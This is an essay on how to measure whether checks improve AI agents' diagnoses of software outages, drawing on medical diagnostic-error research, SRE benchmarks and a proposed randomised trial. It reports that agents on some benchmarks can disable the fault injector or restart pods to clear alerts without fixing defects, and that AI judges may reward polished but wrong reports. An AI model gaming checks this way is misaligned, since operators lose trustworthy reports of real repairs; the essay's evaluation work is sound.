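A team has to know which of its agent's diagnoses were right before it can tell whether a check improves them. Medical researchers call the method they use to determine the correct diagnosis the reference standard. Their experience is useful because they rarely have a perfect one.

### How medicine establishes that a diagnosis was wrong

The table lists the main methods and a rough equivalent of each for live computer systems.

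| Method | What it misses | Rough equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy | Patients who survive, or who die without an autopsy | Examining a saved copy of the failed program |
| Later diagnosis | Patients who recover anyway or go to another doctor | The same failure returning after a repair |
| Record triggers, such as a return visit | Errors that don't lead to the triggering event | An alert firing again soon after an engineer closes the incident |
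| Expert review of records | Anything nobody wrote down | Reviewing logs and messages after an outage |

Autopsies give the firmest answers, but only about patients who died and had an autopsy, who are an unusual group. *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality* cites a systematic review in which the median rate of major errors among such patients was 23.5%. An autopsy can also show that a diagnosis was partly right. In *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care*, doctors had correctly identified the main disease in 28 of 31 children but were wrong about the cause of death in 13.

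A later diagnosis doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a slight fever who is diagnosed with flu. Two days later the fever is higher, and a second doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have missed the pneumonia, or there may have been nothing to find yet.

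Electronic triggers search thousands of records for suspicious patterns, and reviewers then read the flagged records. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* acknowledges that this method can't give the overall error rate, because reviewers never see the errors that the triggers miss. The reviewers also couldn't consistently tell from the records what had contributed to an error, beyond broad categories such as the patient or the provider.

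Most of these methods end with experts judging a case whose outcome they know. Zwaan and Singh discuss a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, but they agreed to try constipation medicine first to avoid a CT scan. She came back the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction. Most of the experts on Zwaan and Singh's panel would have called this a delayed diagnosis if an obstruction had been likely on the first day, and possibly good practice if it had been very unlikely. But reviewers who know about the obstruction tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Similarly, in Zwaan's later survey, the same reasoning seemed more biased when the outcome was bad.

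Reviewers can reduce the problem by reading the record in the order it was written, as Marx and colleagues did in the Swiss hospitals. Marx and colleagues also rated each possible missed opportunity from 1 to 7, counted 5 or more as an error, and referred cases rated 3 or 4 to senior colleagues. Zwaan and Singh recommend a graded scale too, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how many cases were borderline. They also suggest combining several methods, since patients report different errors from those reviewers find in records.

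### Faults with a known cause

Researchers who inject a fault into a computer system avoid most of this uncertainty. They still have to confirm that the fault took effect, because Kubernetes may repair the damage or route around it. *Cloud-OpsBench* started with 800 planned faults and excluded 46 that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Excluding them makes the test fairer, but it also removes faults that come and go, which are among the hardest to diagnose in practice.

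The larger doubt is whether injected faults resemble real ones. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* that simple rules matched or beat leading diagnostic methods on existing benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose a complicated outage.

Clark and colleagues, who built SREGym, object that many benchmarks inject symptoms instead of defects. If a tool kills pods or drops network packets, the only real repair is to stop the tool. In two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find the injecting program and disable it. Repeatedly restarting pods also counts as solving 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. A checking procedure that only encouraged agents to restart pods would look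 effective on those problems.

SREGym's results show that an agent's score depends heavily on the choice of faults. Without added noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with kinds of failure that SREGym introduced. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. There were only 13 new problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. In one new problem, a faulty disk sometimes returned errors when programs read from it. No agent identified the disk as the cause in any run, and several blamed the application for handling the errors badly.

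Recordings of real failures avoid artificial faults, but the correct answer may again be uncertain. *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, by the troubleshooting vendor Traversal, argues that some of OpenRCA's labelled causes can't be identified from the telemetry supplied. An agent that sensibly replies "cause not established" in such a case loses marks. A team should therefore test a check on both artificial faults and recorded failures, and have engineers confirm that the evidence is sufficient to identify the cause.

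### Correct answers with missing evidence

OpenRCA's successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also scores how an agent explains the failure. The team injected faults and traced each one forwards to record how it spread to the symptom. They then tested 11 models on 500 cases.

| What counted as success | Average across models |
|---|---|
| Naming at least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
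| Also connecting it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |
| Naming exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% |

About one in five of the successes in the top row were not supported by a verified path. The stricter scores for fault paths in the study by Lu and colleagues showed the same weakness. The same agents in the bottom row could be described as 76% or 21% accurate, so it matters how a reported accuracy is defined.

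*Cloud-OpsBench* evaluates the evidence an agent collected instead of the path it described. For each of its 754 cases, the researchers list the facts needed to support the diagnosis and accept any query that reveals them. In one case, a service called shippingservice had no pods to send requests to because it was set to use pods labeled "shipping_service", while the actual label was "shippingservice". The agent correctly reported a mismatch, but it had seen only the first of these labels.

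GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases on each of the two test applications, but it had incomplete evidence for nearly half of those correct answers (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other). The researchers audited 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In 22, it had guessed while other causes were still possible. In the other 5, it had good evidence that was missing from the researchers' list.

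Some of these gaps are more serious than others. An error message that almost always comes from one fault is strong evidence by the odds formula, and an engineer may reasonably act on it if the repair is easy to undo. Guessing between two causes that are both still plausible is riskier, even when the guess turns out right. A team evaluating a check should count these two kinds of gap separately, or the check will get as much credit for adding a formality as for preventing a guess.

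Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected everything on the list and still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of cases on one application and 18.1% on the other. A checklist that only confirms the agent ran certain queries would miss all of these errors.

Other benchmarks have begun to grade evidence more strictly. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), nearly all of the 661 evidence checks require the agent to match a numerical condition, so it gets no credit on those checks for merely mentioning a metric. The problem also occurs in programming. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of software agents' successful runs, depending on the model, reached a working fix through a chaotic or unverified process.

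### Several faults at once

In SREGym's 2026 tests, agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of failures correctly and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. "Noise" in the table means brief, unrelated disturbances.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis without noise | Diagnosis with noise | Repair without noise | Repair with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
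| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Noise lowered Claude Code's diagnostic accuracy by 10 points but barely changed its repair rate. A team that measured only whether service recovered would not notice that its agent had become worse at explaining failures.

When a failure had several causes, the agents tended to identify only some of them. In one problem, an application setting made the system do unnecessary work while a cap limited its resources. Agents usually found the setting and overlooked the cap. In one run on a problem of this type, Codex found the cap but dismissed the faulty setting as a side effect. No run identified both causes.

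This only partly resembles satisfaction of search, because the two conditions interact and the cap produces no error message, so an agent might have missed it even with nothing else to find. To separate these explanations, researchers could test each fault alone and then both together. If an agent usually finds the cap when it is the only fault but misses it when the faulty setting is also present, finding the setting probably ended the search. A check against satisfaction of search should reduce that difference without making the agent report second faults that don't exist, as many of the medical students in Sherbino's trial did.

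### Extra suspects and the newest models

A benchmark has to decide how to treat an agent that names the true cause along with several innocent components. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version of ITBench that the testing company launched with IBM in May, gives zero if the agent misses any true cause. Otherwise the score is

score = true causes named / all suspects named

Suppose the webhook is the only cause of the nginx-thrift failure. An agent that names only the webhook scores 1, and one that also names a traffic surge scores 0.5. An agent that lists the webhook and four other possible causes scores 0.2, even though an engineer might find that list helpful. This rule suits an agent that will act on its own answer, but it could penalise a check that works when the agent is writing a differential diagnosis for someone else to test.

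Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Longer investigations didn't score higher. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis reports that models that investigated too much tended to add side effects or the fault injector to their list of causes. Agents lose marks for naming the injector even though it did start the failure, so some of this penalty comes from using artificial faults.

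Newer models do better. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%). GPT-6 Astra averaged the fewest turns (12.9) but was not among the top three.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, was right in all 108 trials of another benchmark, *RCA Bench*, from Edge Delta, which sells monitoring tools. Gemini 4 Argon has since matched that score. Agents must identify which code change caused an incident, and they get no credit for blaming an unrelated change that went live at about the same time. Some incidents weren't caused by any code change, so an agent can't succeed by always blaming the latest release. But if an agent makes no mistakes on a benchmark, its results there can't be used to test whether a check catches mistakes, only whether the check raises false alarms.

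Average scores may also be a poor guide to how well a method works on a particular system. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between diagnostic methods using their results on other systems, then tested the choice on the system left out. This picked the worse method for up to 5 of 11 subsystems, and the largest loss was 24.8 percentage points. A team should therefore test a check on failures from its own systems before relying on it.

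### When an AI model grades the diagnosis

Agents describe the same cause in many ways, so researchers need a way to grade free text. Riddell and colleagues point out that comparing an agent's wording with a reference answer can hide mistakes. For example, "nginx-thrift ran out of memory because of a leak" shares most of its words with "nginx-thrift ran out of memory because of a webhook" but gives a different cause.

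Many researchers now use an AI model to judge answers. *SymDiag* (2026) warns that such judges can be inconsistent and may prefer fluent but flawed reasoning. Clark and colleagues try to limit this with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the right component and whether it avoids blaming healthy ones. When the questions are weighted equally, an answer passes if it satisfies at least seven.

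Clark and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 diagnoses that a human expert had also graded. The judge and the expert agreed on 95, with a kappa of 0.90. Two other models agreed with the expert less often, GPT-5.4 on 85% and Kimi K2.5 on 88%, but agreed with each other on 97%. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions matter more than the choice of judge. But models often share errors, and if these two do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Sonnet 4.6 also graded agents that ran on Sonnet 4.6, and comparing its grades with one expert's is a limited way to rule out favouritism.

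A judge's errors do more harm when they affect one side of a comparison more than the other. Suppose a check raises true accuracy from 70% to 74%, and the judge misgrades 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy rises from 68.0% to 71.6%, slightly less than the true improvement. Now suppose the check doesn't improve accuracy but makes reports more polished, so the judge passes 15% of wrong answers instead of 5%. Measured accuracy still rises from 68% to 71%, so the team adopts a check that doesn't help.

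Teams can test the judge itself. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses 637 pairs of agent records. In each pair, one record has a fault that the researchers inserted, and the other is a matching record without it. A judge that flags every record as faulty catches all the inserted faults but is wrong about the clean records. A team testing a checking procedure could add pairs in which the same wrong diagnosis appears in a plain report and a polished one, to see whether the polish changes the judge's verdict.

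Checking a repair takes less judgement, because software can test whether the system works again. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) reruns the original failure after an agent has edited the faulty code. Three models without extended reasoning each fixed only one of five incidents, mainly because they never finished. A judge who read only completed reports would have missed the unfinished attempts. But as the SREGym results showed, a successful repair can't confirm the diagnosis.

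### What a check costs

Zwaan and Singh note that researchers usually look for missed diseases and pay less attention to unnecessary diagnoses. Testing more people with chronic diarrhoea for coeliac disease would find more cases, but would also give some people with irritable bowel syndrome a false positive. Checking an agent involves the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 diagnoses and 900 are right. A checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and an engineer investigates every flagged diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

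| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 20 | 80 |

The checker stops 80 errors, misses 20 and delays 90 correct actions. Accuracy among the diagnoses it passes is 810 / 830, or about 97.6%, compared with 90% before checking. But the agent is no better at diagnosis. The checker has set aside 170 cases, and an engineer still has to solve the 80 wrong ones and release the 90 right ones.

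Whether the checker is worthwhile depends on how much time a wrong action loses. If each check takes 2 minutes and each false alarm delays a correct action by 10 minutes, the checker adds 1,000 × 2 + 90 × 10 = 2,900 minutes, so each of the 80 errors it stops must save more than 36 minutes on average. In the webhook example, wrongly exempting a pod lost 2 minutes and wrongly deleting the webhook lost 600, so the team should run this check before a deletion but not before an exemption.

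The same checker becomes harder to justify as the agent improves:

| Right before checking | Errors stopped | Correct actions delayed | Accuracy among those passed | Saving needed per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 320 | 60 | 87.1% | 8 minutes |
| 900 of 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 97.6% | 36 minutes |
| 990 of 1,000 | 8 | 99 | 99.8% | 374 minutes |

In the bottom row, 99 of the 107 flags are false alarms, so engineers would probably start to ignore the flags. The table also assumes that the checker still catches 80% of errors when only the hardest ones remain, which is optimistic.

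Checks vary in how much accuracy they add for the extra tokens they use. *Cloud-OpsBench* compared a standard agent with one that reviewed its diagnosis against the evidence and could investigate further, both using the model GLM-5.1. On the smaller application, accuracy rose from 81% to 84%, and the agent used 39% more tokens. On the larger one, accuracy rose from 55% to 57% with 78% more tokens, but the share of investigations with complete evidence fell from 38% to 36%.

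### A randomised trial of a check

A trial could begin with injected faults and continue with live incidents. In both stages, the agent would first investigate as usual and submit a diagnosis. Only then would software randomly assign the case to one of three arms:

- **No check.** The team acts on the diagnosis under its normal rules.
- **More investigation.** The agent gets the same extra time and queries as in the checking arm, but no instruction to check its diagnosis.
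- **Check.** The agent or reviewer follows the procedure under test, and an engineer resolves any flag before the repair.

The middle arm separates the effect of the check from that of any extra queries. Assigning the arm after the first diagnosis prevents anyone from putting less effort into an answer they know they can change, as the doctors in the nephrology trial may have done. With injected faults, researchers can copy the system and the agent's record right after the first diagnosis and run all three arms from there, but a live incident can go through only one arm. The analysis should group incidents with the same cause, because ten failures from one webhook are not independent tests.

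The people who establish the true cause of an incident should not know whether the check flagged the diagnosis, even though the engineers responding to the incident will. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that reviewers who know a test was positive may search harder for disease, and that if the test result forms part of the reference standard, the test will look more accurate than it is. For live incidents, two engineers who took no part in the response should therefore read the telemetry in time order, without seeing the agent's report or knowing which study arm the incident was in. They would grade how sure they are of the cause, and a third engineer would settle disagreements.

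Teams also have to review diagnoses that the checker passed, because they won't find the errors it missed by investigating only the flagged ones. In the example with 1,000 diagnoses, only 20 of the 830 that passed are wrong, so a random sample of 100 of those would contain two or three errors on average.

The main outcome should be what happens to the service, since a check can improve reports without preventing any harm.

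| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Wrong repairs (main outcome) | Repairs aimed at something that did not cause the failure |
| Harm from wrong repairs | Extra failed requests, lost or exposed data, and time spent undoing the change |
| Time lost | Minutes until users' requests succeed again, including checking and waiting for an engineer |
| False alarms | Correct diagnoses that the checker flagged, and the delay to each repair |
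| Quality of the diagnosis | Whether it names every cause, adds innocent ones and has the evidence to support it |
| Engineers' work | Minutes spent reading reports and resolving flags |

The results should include cases where the agent ran out of time or the reviewers couldn't establish the cause. If slow checks time out on the hardest incidents and the team drops those cases, the checking arm will look better than it was.

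The smaller the check's effect, the more incidents a trial needs to detect it. If the check cuts wrong repairs from 10% of incidents to 2%, a trial with about 140 independent incidents in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it cuts them only to 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 per arm. Few teams have that many serious incidents, so they would have to rely on injected faults to detect modest benefits.

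People may also behave differently because they are in a trial. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* states that its results are likely to underestimate errors, partly because the doctors had volunteered and knew that researchers were observing them. Including every on-call engineer and running the trial for several months would reduce this effect, though probably not remove it.

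Even a large trial may contain no disasters. If none occur in 140 incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The team should therefore try irreversible repairs, such as deleting data, only on copies of the system. It should report the harm each repair would have done separately from the average time saved.
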